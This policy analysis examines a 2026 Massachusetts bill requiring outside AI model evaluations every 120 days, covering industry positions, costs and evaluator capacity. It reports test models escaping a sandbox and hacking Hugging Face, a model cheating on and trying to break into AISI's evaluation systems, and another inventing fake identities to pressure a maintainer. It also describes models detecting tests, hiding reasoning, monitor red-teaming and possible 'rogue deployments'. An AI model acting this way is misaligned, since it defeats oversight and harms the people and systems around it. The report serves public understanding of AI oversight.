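OpenAI wrote to the conference committee and Senator Finegold on 18 and 19 August, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead (Drecksler, 2026, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*). OpenAI warned in the letters that "fragmented oversight" around the country would be an "unhappy result" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). OpenAI's Donnie Fowler told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." OpenAI also warns that the evaluations would slow the release of models that help people defend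 computer systems.

The company had made a fuller argument on 15 July, nine days before the Senate vote, without mentioning Massachusetts. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) urged states to agree on incident reporting, independent audits, and published safety frameworks with risk assessments. He said anything more risked "policy creep". He also argued that states should not conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems.

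Under amendment 471, private evaluators would conduct the reviews, not Massachusetts officials. That answers part of Lehane's objection, but his point about classified systems still has some merit. An evaluator without a security clearance can't easily tell whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons comes close to a secret design. Federal experts could, so they are probably the better judges of that category of risk. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks and loss of control, where an outsider can learn a lot by testing the model.

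According to Drecksler's summary, Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, which leaves both the results and compliance uncertain. PYMNTS does not mention Meta or xAI in its account of the dispute.

Business groups mostly side with OpenAI and Google. The Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce opposed amendment 471 before the Senate adopted it, in a letter of 21 July on behalf of 1,200 member organizations (*Chamber Offers Comments on Senate Economic Development Legislation*). The chamber was concerned about compliance costs, the protection of trade secrets and new cybersecurity risks. It also warned that companies might move their work to New York or California, which have lighter rules.

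A developer that left Boston but kept selling to Massachusetts customers would probably still have to comply, because the bill defines the companies it covers by their computing power and revenue, not by where they have offices. Most of the start-ups the chamber hopes to attract earn far less than $500 million. A strict law might still put off some founders who expect to grow or who don't check the thresholds, but this effect would be smaller than the one the chamber describes.

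The chamber's complaint about procedure is stronger. It wanted lawmakers to consider the rules separately from the economic development bill, with more consultation. The evaluations did enter the bill through a floor amendment, with little recorded debate. But in the same letter, the chamber supports changes to zoning, energy codes and utility rates in that bill without asking lawmakers to consider them separately.

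The safety groups Encode and the Secure AI Project support the proposal. PYMNTS reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told The Information the group had sent the conference committee a letter of support. Finegold agrees with part of OpenAI's argument. According to Moberg, he said at the Boston event that states should not be the ones pursuing AI legislation, but that they would keep "stepping forward" until there was a federal law.

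### The attack on Hugging Face

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. They reached the open internet and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August, a group of US senators wrote that nobody had instructed the models to do this (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and within days Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes.

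Constantin reports that none of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules. By 31 July, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) had called the attack "a historic inflection point" and demanded an investigation and federal oversight. In Massachusetts, the evaluation requirement was already in the June draft, so the attack could not have inspired it. But the attack gave supporters a vivid example while the conference committee was negotiating, and The Information's report on the dispute placed the bill in the context of growing concern about rogue AI agents.

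The attack most clearly supports the bill's wider definition of an incident. Under the Senate's text, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to the attorney general, even though it injured nobody. The attack also supports letting outsiders examine models before release, since the two models involved were still in testing.

The accident is weaker evidence for requiring an evaluation every 120 days. An evaluator who asked how the sandbox was separated from the internet might have found the weakness. But if the models were only a few weeks old, the last evaluation could have ended before they existed. A rule that developers monitor models continuously during testing would fit this kind of accident better.

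OpenAI asked California for such a rule on 21 August, three days after its first letter to Massachusetts. It wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

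### Would evaluations delay cybersecurity models?

A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a hospital fix its systems or help a criminal break into them. Lehane writes in *Strategic compute letter* that OpenAI tries to give defenders the strongest useful models before adversaries can exploit the same advances. Colin Mahony, who runs the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, told the Boston audience that attackers currently have the advantage, though defenders are also using AI well. If the evaluations did keep such models from defenders for several months, that would be a serious drawback.

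Because no release has to wait for an evaluation, any delay would have to come about indirectly. There are a few plausible ways.

One concern is staff time. Evaluators would need to question the engineers who understand a model's safeguards, and those engineers are often busy preparing the next release. If an evaluation took half the time of five specialists for four weeks, it would use 50 working days. Four evaluations would use 200, a little less than one full-time employee works in a year. A large developer can spare that time, but an evaluation in the last weeks before a launch might delay it by a week or two. The developer could usually avoid the delay by holding the evaluation early.

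Giving evaluators access would also take some work. The developer might have to prepare secure rooms, a version of the model without its safeguards, and enough computing power to run the tests. Lehane complains of a "strategic compute shortage", and evaluators would be using chips that could otherwise serve customers. But they would probably need little computing power by a large developer's standards, judging by the tokens METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Most of the preparation would also be easier the second time.

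The longest delays would probably come from companies that expect a critical public report and hold a model back until they have fixed the problem. If evaluators found that a model would write working attack code for anyone who claimed to be a security researcher, the company might spend three weeks correcting it. That delay would protect the same hospitals that OpenAI wants to help. If the evaluators were wrong, defenders would get the model three weeks late for no benefit. Both will happen sometimes, and it is hard to predict which will be more common.

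A developer can also release a model in stages. It could give a new model to selected hospitals, banks and power companies on the first day, and let evaluators examine it before everyone else gets it. OpenAI's argument for helping defenders first depends on a period when attackers do not have the model. An evaluation during that period would not have to delay anyone OpenAI is trying to help.

In the summer of 2026, federal testing was also a likelier cause of delay than a state bill that had not become law. Lehane wrote in July that the federal government was already testing models' cyber abilities before it had finished its rules for those tests, and he complained of an "undefined federal process". The senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". OpenAI could reasonably fear that Massachusetts would add another layer of evaluation. But the Massachusetts evaluations,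 unlike the federal tests, would not have to take place before release.

OpenAI's warning is partly right. The evaluations might occasionally delay a release by a week or two, and a company might choose to wait longer after a bad result. But the bill gives no reason to expect routine delays of months.

### The cost of different rules and the cost of a stricter one

Fowler's complaint about confusion combines the cost of evaluations with the cost of inconsistent state requirements. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and a developer needs three a year, for a total of $6 million. If four states each required separate evaluations in their own format, the developer would pay $24 million. The extra $18 million would come from inconsistency, but the developer would pay the other $6 million even if all four states had identical laws.

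Massachusetts would be the only state requiring these evaluations, so at first nearly all of the cost would come from its stricter rule. OpenAI may think the rule is not worth $6 million, or whatever it would actually cost. But that is an argument against evaluations, and it would also apply to a uniform national requirement.

Differences between the state laws would create some extra work for developers from the start. They would face yearly audits in both Illinois and Massachusetts, on slightly different subjects, though one auditor could probably do both in a single visit and add a few pages for Massachusetts. The deadlines for incident reports also differ, but a company that reports everything within 72 hours will meet the 15-day deadline too.

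Direct conflicts, where obeying one state means disobeying another, are much rarer, though the Senate's July draft comes close to creating one. Illinois requires a developer to publish a material change to its framework within 30 days, while the drafting slip in the Senate's version would make the developer wait at least 30 days. Under a literal reading, a company could satisfy both only by publishing on the thirtieth day. This is a good example of the confusion Fowler describes, but the conference committee could remove it by correcting a few words.

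One evaluation could probably serve several states. *LawAI Research Notes II* proposes a "superset" program, in which a company prepares the model report described in the EU's Code of Practice, with external evaluations and security reviews, and reuses it to meet state requirements. These include rules on auditors in Illinois and Michigan and on transparency in New York and California. The memo also warns of duplication and box-ticking. A Massachusetts evaluation includes a critique of the developer's latest risk report, which a European report might lack, so it would be easier to reuse a Massachusetts evaluation elsewhere than to reuse another jurisdiction's report in Massachusetts.

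Amendment 471 has no clause on accepting an evaluation done for another state. A developer could still use the same evaluator and tests for both states, as long as the report covers everything Massachusetts requires. If another state later asked for evaluations every 90 days, a company could follow that schedule and satisfy both states. The larger danger is that each new state would require different contents in the report. A clause recognizing equivalent evaluations would reduce that danger, especially if other states copied it.

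OpenAI's own record also makes a strict rule of uniformity hard to defend, because the company evidently accepts that the common standard has to rise sometimes. Lehane praised Illinois for adding independent verification to what California and New York had done. If Illinois had copied its neighbors, the law OpenAI now recommends to Massachusetts would not include an audit. OpenAI's request to California would also take that state beyond the others, at least until they caught up.

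A more careful version of the argument still holds. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, but there is none yet on evaluations. If Massachusetts, Michigan and three other states each tried a different design at once, developers would bear the costs of all five before anyone knew which worked. Later states therefore have a reason to wait and copy the best design, though this gives little reason for every state to hold off.

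### Google's objection and how standards develop

Google is right that there are no settled standards for these tests. The attorney general's standards could come after the first evaluations. Even if they came sooner, they would not resolve Google's complaint, because they would cover evaluators' qualifications and not their methods.

The choice of test could greatly affect the results. The same model might look dangerous when one evaluator gives novices a week in a laboratory with its help, but harmless when another asks it 300 written questions. A reader comparing two companies' reports could not tell whether one had a safer model or an easier test.

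Compliance is less uncertain than Google suggests. A developer has to hire an independent evaluator on time, provide access, answer reasonable questions and link to the report, but it does not have to pass the evaluation. There could still be disputes about whether a cursory evaluation counts or whether an evaluator was qualified. But if a company hires a respected evaluator and cooperates, a harsh conclusion is unlikely to put it out of compliance.

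Trade groups made a similar argument against audits. CCIA and SIIA warned the legislature on 1 July that audits without a trusted framework could become "process for process's sake". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two other trade groups, joined CCIA in opposing the Illinois audit on these grounds.

The best reply is that standards usually develop through practice. US law began requiring audited accounts from companies with publicly traded securities in the 1930s, but the accounting profession did not adopt its generally accepted auditing standards until the late 1940s. Accountants learned much of what a proper audit involved by doing audits and seeing what they missed.

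In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have reported millions of dollars' worth of inventory that did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the goods because standard practice did not require it. The profession changed that practice the next year. An early AI evaluation could also miss a serious problem because standard practice did not require the check that would have revealed it, and the public might trust the evaluation more than it deserved.

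Waiting also has a problem, because the models keep changing. The Cato Institute's *Testimony re bills related artificial intelligence algorithms*, which concerns other Massachusetts AI proposals, argues against state rules on the grounds that new evaluation criteria become obsolete almost as soon as they appear. This argument also counts against Google's position, because a standard that experts finished before the first evaluation might describe models nobody still used. Amendment 471 does not write any particular test into law, so evaluators could change their tests every few months, but their results would then be harder to compare.

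On balance, the lack of standards is a good reason to read the first reports cautiously and to treat differences between companies as weak evidence, but it is not a strong reason to have no reports. Evaluators would have to publish their methods, so by the third or fourth round they could see which tests had found problems and copy them.

### Where Anthropic asks for more than the bill gives

According to Moberg, Peters also said in Boston that the government needs "the power to step in" when a company's claim of safety turns out to be false. The Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic has praised, does not give the state that power. Anthropic's praise would still be consistent with Peters's remark if it sees the evaluations as a first step, since officials would need some independent evidence before they could sensibly block a model.

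On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government ask a court to block a model, but only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. It would also override some state AI laws, including those on third-party evaluation. Anthropic was therefore supporting the Massachusetts requirement while circulating a federal bill that could have canceled it.

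Encode and Anthropic are on the same side in Massachusetts, but Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The two positions may be compatible. Anthropic has long preferred federal rules and supported state laws in their absence, so it could want Massachusetts to act now and Congress to replace the state's rules later. If the federal replacement were weaker, Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations would matter much less.

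### Commercial interests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all established companies, and two of the three oppose the bill. Start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue would not need evaluations. The common charge that AI regulation protects established companies from new competitors therefore does not explain this dispute very well.

A narrower version of the charge is stronger. A fixed cost of $6 million a year would be 1.2% of revenue for a developer that had just reached $500 million, but only 0.03% for one with $20 billion. The requirement would therefore take a larger share of revenue from a company that had recently grown large enough to challenge the leaders. That might deter a few investors, though such a company would already spend far more than 1.2% of its revenue on computing.

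Anthropic could also gain an advantage over its present rivals. If it already does more of this work than they do, the law would raise their costs more than its own. It has built its reputation on pushing for tough AI rules, as Stanciuc points out, and a favorable outside report would help it sell to cautious customers. Anthropic has also tried to influence the debate by paying for the MassINC poll and sponsoring the September event at which Peters and Finegold spoke. Its employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while lawmakers were considering the rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). These donations came from employees, not the company, and the total does not show that they changed anyone's position.

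OpenAI and Google have an interest in opposing the proposal, because evaluations would cost them money and might embarrass them. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about embarrassment after the Hugging Face attack. The Illinois audit that OpenAI prefers would measure the company against a framework it wrote itself. Google would benefit from any delay while experts worked out standards, because it would not need to hire evaluators in the meantime.

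None of this settles who is right. The companies' motives are a good reason to check their claims, and readers can check most of them against the text of the bill. OpenAI's point about classified information and Anthropic's point about homework would be just as sound if a university had made them.

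## 2026: what outside evaluators have been able to do

Outside evaluators completed several useful studies of frontier AI in 2026. The best-documented ones took three to eleven weeks, well within the 120 days the Massachusetts proposal would allow. But each study dealt with one or two questions, while the proposal would require every evaluator to cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, the automation of AI research and the developer's own risk report. The developers also took part voluntarily and could limit what the evaluators saw or published.

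### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

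Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

For this study, though, METR worked from records and interviews, without testing the unreleased models or asking for access to them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Records are a reasonable basis for judging the speed of research but would be a poor one for judging whether a model can coach someone through making a virus.

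METR's main calculation used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR estimated how quickly the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

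In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A compliance auditor might well have accepted the public wording because 1.97 is less than 2.

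Readers cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

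Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion by then.

The assessment has had little visible effect on what Anthropic discloses. On 4 December, White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, but declined to give the committee the unredacted report.

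Amendment 471 would only partly improve on this arrangement. Evaluators would have a legal right to the materials they reasonably need, so a developer could not withdraw a check that the law requires. However, the required subjects do not clearly include the split of computing power, and the amendment permits redactions to protect trade secrets, so the Massachusetts public might see no more of the evidence than the House of Commons did.

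### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic publishes voluntarily. These reviews are close to the critique that Massachusetts would require. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not support it.

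Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, its framing and the lack of detail in the answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

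METR published a second version of its review to match revisions it expected Anthropic to make. The review led Anthropic to correct its published reasoning even though METR had no power to block the model, which is roughly what supporters of the Massachusetts proposal hope for.

The time such a review takes varies considerably. Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work was dated 11 February, and METR (2026) published a review 29 days later, on 12 March. The review of the August risk report took much longer. METR published its findings on 5 November, and they concerned models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier.

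In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This warning came almost four months late, which made it much less useful. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had separately evaluated in September.

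The length of the reports is one reason for delay. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi counts 186 pages in the August edition, almost all of them new. Assessing a document like that would be only part of a Massachusetts evaluator's job.

### Three weeks of looking for weaknesses

Some of the most productive projects were also the smallest. In March, METR's *Updates* reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, looking for ways an agent could misbehave unnoticed. The tester found several new vulnerabilities.

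METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one person to OpenAI for a similar exercise and reported in October that they had also found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A second evaluation four months later could check the fixes. That is a good reason for regular evaluations, because a company has less incentive to claim a fix it has not made if someone will soon test it.

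METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, conducted between 16 February and 16 March. This time METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge.

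This pilot is the best evidence that several large developers can be evaluated on the same schedule. Four companies took part within the same month, and METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the pilot only addressed the risk from agents inside the companies, not whether the models could help outsiders make weapons.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

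The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers more of the subjects in the Massachusetts proposal than METR does. By December 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. Its work covers cybersecurity, models' help with biology and chemistry, their autonomous behavior and the strength of their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute tests some models before their release.

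To test safeguards, its staff measure how long it takes them to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The UK government reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase.

This measure is simple and repeatable, and it gives developers something specific to improve. The institute works with them on their safeguards, but its staff eventually found a way around those of every system they tested. A delay of several hours may deter a casual user but probably not a determined terrorist group. A less skilled evaluator would also take longer to get through, which would make the same model look safer.

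Models sometimes cheat in the institute's tests. The institute built an automated monitor to detect cheating, then ran it on cases people had already identified to see how many it missed. If a monitor catches 40 of 50 known cases and then flags 100 attempts in a new set of tests, the true number is probably nearer 125. This correction works only if the new attempts resemble the known ones. The institute treats its own counts as a lower bound.

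In one cyber test, a setup mistake made the task impossible. AISI reported that the model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage. In another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny. AISI has not found evidence of real-world harm.

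Both tests revealed behavior the public would want to know about. They also showed that an evaluation can be dangerous if the evaluator does not contain the model properly. Amendment 471 sets no security standard for evaluators' own systems.

### When a model suspects it is being tested

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. For example, evaluators might give a model a task that it could finish faster by switching off a security monitor, and see whether it leaves the monitor on.

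The result of such a test applies to real use only if the model would behave the same way in both. A driver who slows down for every visible speed camera will have a perfect record on camera, however fast they drive elsewhere. Likewise, if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results don't show how it behaves in real use.

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests. The model suspects a test in 960 of them and never misbehaves in those, but it misbehaves in two of the other 40. The overall rate of misbehavior is 0.2%, but the rate when the model does not suspect a test is 5%. If it rarely suspects a test in real use, the second rate is the relevant one. With only 40 cases, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. Even if the model had behaved perfectly in all 40, a true rate as high as 7% would be hard to rule out.

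A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 was pretending. But an evaluator cannot tell from the test alone whether it was.

This problem affects tests of ability less. A model that breaks into a practice network during a test has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected the test. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because it might perform below its ability if it detects signs of a test. Evaluators can therefore be more confident when they find a dangerous ability than when they find none.

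Evaluators cannot solve this just by reading the model's reasoning. The institute also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a later model never mentions being in a test, it may no longer suspect one, or it may suspect one without writing that down.

A better approach is to rely less on staged tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analyzing past incidents at the developer and asking whether training may have hidden evidence of worse behavior. It also proposes asking whether internal agents could get away with serious harm if they tried. Evaluators can partly answer this last question by attacking the monitoring system, as the testers at Anthropic and OpenAI did, without knowing what the model believes.

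AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 study drawing on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into three tasks: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Evaluators who could read records of real use and past incidents would depend less on the audits, which suffer most when models can tell they are being tested. Amendment 471 gives evaluators a reasonable claim to these records but does not mention the records themselves. Naming them in the text would make the evaluations considerably more informative.

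### Who could do the work

Estimates of how many developers meet the bill's thresholds range from two (CSIS) to five (San Francisco Public Press). Each developer would need three or four evaluations a year, for a total of 6 to 20. The total could be higher if a developer updates its risk report more often than the law requires.

The table shows some of the organizations that could cover each subject.

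| Subject | Possible evaluators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | SecureBio, UK AI Security Institute | Realistic experiments with novices are slow |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Mainly government laboratories | The relevant designs are secret |
| Cyberattacks without supervision | UK AI Security Institute, commercial security firms | The model may attack real systems |
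| Loss of control | METR, Redwood Research, UK AI Security Institute | The model may recognize the test |
| Automation of AI research | METR | Developers keep the best evidence confidential |

No single organization covers everything, and several may not be available to developers. The UK institute answers to the British government and has no duty to help a company comply with Massachusetts law. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, so it chooses its own projects and a developer could not simply hire it. Developers would almost certainly have to divide an evaluation among specialists, which Amendment 471 allows.

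METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, which allows a rough staffing estimate. If covering the bill's other subjects and critiquing the risk report brought the total to five pieces of work that size, a full evaluation would take about 140 person-weeks, or 12 to 13 people for eleven weeks. At 46 working weeks per person, 6 evaluations a year would occupy about 18 full-time specialists, and 20 would occupy about 60.

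This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Later evaluations should be quicker, because the evaluator would already know the company, but laboratory experiments on biological risk could take much more work than reading records. Still, the estimate suggests a need for dozens of people rather than thousands.

The cost looks manageable too. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, including office space and security, the labor for one evaluation costs about $1.5 million. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 of tokens. Adding the same amount for tokens brings the total to about $1.9 million per evaluation, or between $11 million and $38 million a year for all the developers together.

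Evaluators have already attracted more money than the Massachusetts evaluations are estimated to cost. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together, that is at least $400 million a year, or at least ten times the upper estimate for the Massachusetts evaluations.

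Accenture's work will include attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing alignment. The firm could add a lot of staff quickly. But it has committed $1 billion to a joint effort with Anthropic, so it might struggle to show that it is independent of Anthropic under amendment 471. It could still evaluate Anthropic's rivals.

Funding will not immediately produce experienced evaluators. The field is so small that a member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such conflicts will be common while developers and evaluators recruit from the same few hundred people.

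Evaluators would also need better security as they learned more secrets. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. The Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce's warning about new cybersecurity risks has some basis. Letting evaluators work on the developer's premises, as METR did at Anthropic, reduces these risks.

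Shared tools would help new evaluators get started. In June, AISI began releasing parts of its evaluation software for anyone to use. Common tools might also make results easier to compare, a problem Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, raised at a conference in October. According to EconoTimes, she warned that testing a model alone can be misleading because a weaker model with better surrounding software may outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tested a model alone in January and a complete agent in May could easily mistake the difference for progress.

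### Four months compared with the pace of releases

Developers release models more often than Massachusetts would require evaluations. Anthropic introduced at least five notable models between February and November 2026: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. That is about one every ten weeks, so a 120-day interval would usually include one or two new models from Anthropic alone.

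If evaluators had assessed Anthropic's models on 5 February, the day Opus 4.6 came out, and then every 120 days, the next dates would have been 5 June, 3 October and 31 January 2027. They would have assessed Mythos Preview 59 days after its release on 7 April, Opus 5.5 a week or two after its release in September, and Mythos 5.2 at least two months after its release in November. METR actually evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release.

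If the required evaluation took place every 5 February, none of the four later models would have had one until February 2027. For Mythos Preview, that would have meant a ten-month delay. By then it would have been several models out of date, and the evaluation would have been mostly of historical interest.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress makes the difference larger. If models now improve 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025, 120 days brings as much progress as 228 days did then, and a year brings nearly two years' worth. At METR's high estimate of three times, almost a year of progress at the old rate would occur between evaluations even on the four-monthly schedule.

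So four months is a sensible interval and a year is too long for this purpose, but evaluations every four months would still miss a good deal. A company could train a model, use it internally and replace it between two visits. If its monitoring had a weakness from March to April, an evaluator who arrived in June might never learn of it without the records. A new model could also reach millions of customers weeks before anyone assessed it.

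Evaluating every model before release would close the last of these gaps, but outside evaluators have found it hard to keep doing so. METR's list of model evaluations made in partnership with a developer has six entries for 2025 and only two for 2026 by late September, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR had put more of its effort into studying whole companies. It has argued since January 2025 that testing before release does not manage the risk adequately, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

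A team that stays inside the company avoids much of the problem. Anthropic writes that such "embedded" evaluators can watch models develop during training and follow deployment decisions. It has compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' position, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR was at Anthropic by invitation. A developer could meet amendment 471's 120-day requirement with an embedded team that reported every four months, and this would probably produce better evaluations than bringing in a new team each time.

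### California's first year without required evaluations

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, considers how to put California's SB 53 into effect. It supports the law and describes it as a way to gather evidence for later policies, since acting too soon could lock in bad rules and waiting could expose people to serious harm.

The Carnegie report also concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. It argues that the law should respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The Massachusetts proposal would address all three, with evaluations, a wider definition of an incident and a required assessment of research automation. But the report does not endorse the Massachusetts design or show that an evaluation every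 120 days would work. Its contributors include people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that handles incident reports, so it reflects a good deal of inside knowledge and some possible conflicts of interest.

The 2026 record supports their concern about evaluations. METR scrutinized Anthropic by far the most, reviewing three risk reports, testing its monitoring and conducting the eleven-week assessment. OpenAI had a model evaluation, a test of its monitoring and the Hugging Face investigation. METR's public record for Google and Meta in 2026 consists mainly of the one-month pilot. xAI has given METR access and tokens, but METR's list of model evaluations includes no xAI models.

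A legal duty would matter most for the companies that now get the least scrutiny. Evaluations of those companies would probably be worse, at least initially, because METR's best work depended on company staff who were willing to explain the numbers. A reluctant developer could answer each question narrowly and slowly. METR noted that it might lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Under the Massachusetts proposal, a developer could still decline to rehire a critic, but it would have to give another evaluator access within four months.

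## September to December 2026: negotiations in Boston and bills in Congress

In early December 2026, six state legislators were still negotiating the economic development bill, with about a month left in the session. Even if they kept the evaluation requirement, Congress could override it before the first evaluation. Several federal proposals would do that, but none had become law.

### The six negotiators

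The Senate appointed Barry Finegold, Michael Rodrigues and Peter Durant to the conference committee on 30 July. The House appointed Aaron Michlewitz, Carole Fiola and Michael Soter. Finegold sponsored the AI provisions, according to Mendelsohn. Rodrigues and Michlewitz chair their chambers' Ways and Means committees, so they probably have the most influence over the final text.

Michlewitz's committee released the July draft that left out the AI chapter. Neither he nor House Speaker Ron Mariano seems to have explained the omission publicly. They may oppose the evaluations, or they may have wanted a simpler bill or something to trade with the Senate later. Rodrigues's committee first proposed only a study of outside checks, so he might accept less than amendment 471 requires.

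The committee could compromise between the two versions. It could keep the yearly audit and drop the evaluations, which is close to what OpenAI requested and would give Massachusetts roughly the same outside check as Illinois. It could return to the June draft's 180-day interval, or revive the study commission.

Governor Healey has no known public position on the evaluations. In August she signed an executive order that CBS News' *Gov. Healey signs executive order on new Massachusetts data centers* describes as guardrails on the construction of new data centers, but the order gives little indication of her views on testing models.

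### The rest of the bill

Most of the disagreements between the two chambers have nothing to do with AI. The Senate added what the Daily Hampshire Gazette calls a controversial change to a voter-approved law that gives taxpayers rebates when state revenue exceeds a limit. The House left out the governor's main proposal and added new housing and transportation policies, according to the newspaper's *House readies $425M economic bill, minus Healey's centerpiece proposal* (2026). The Senate's version would also ban cryptocurrency kiosks used in scams, reclassify electric bikes and make it easier for physical therapists from other states to work in Massachusetts, according to the Chelsea Record's *DiDomenico Secures $5 Million and Key Legislative Wins* (2026).

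Any of these could delay the AI act or become part of a trade. For example, if House leaders care most about housing and senators care most about the tax law, either side might give up the evaluations to get what it wants.

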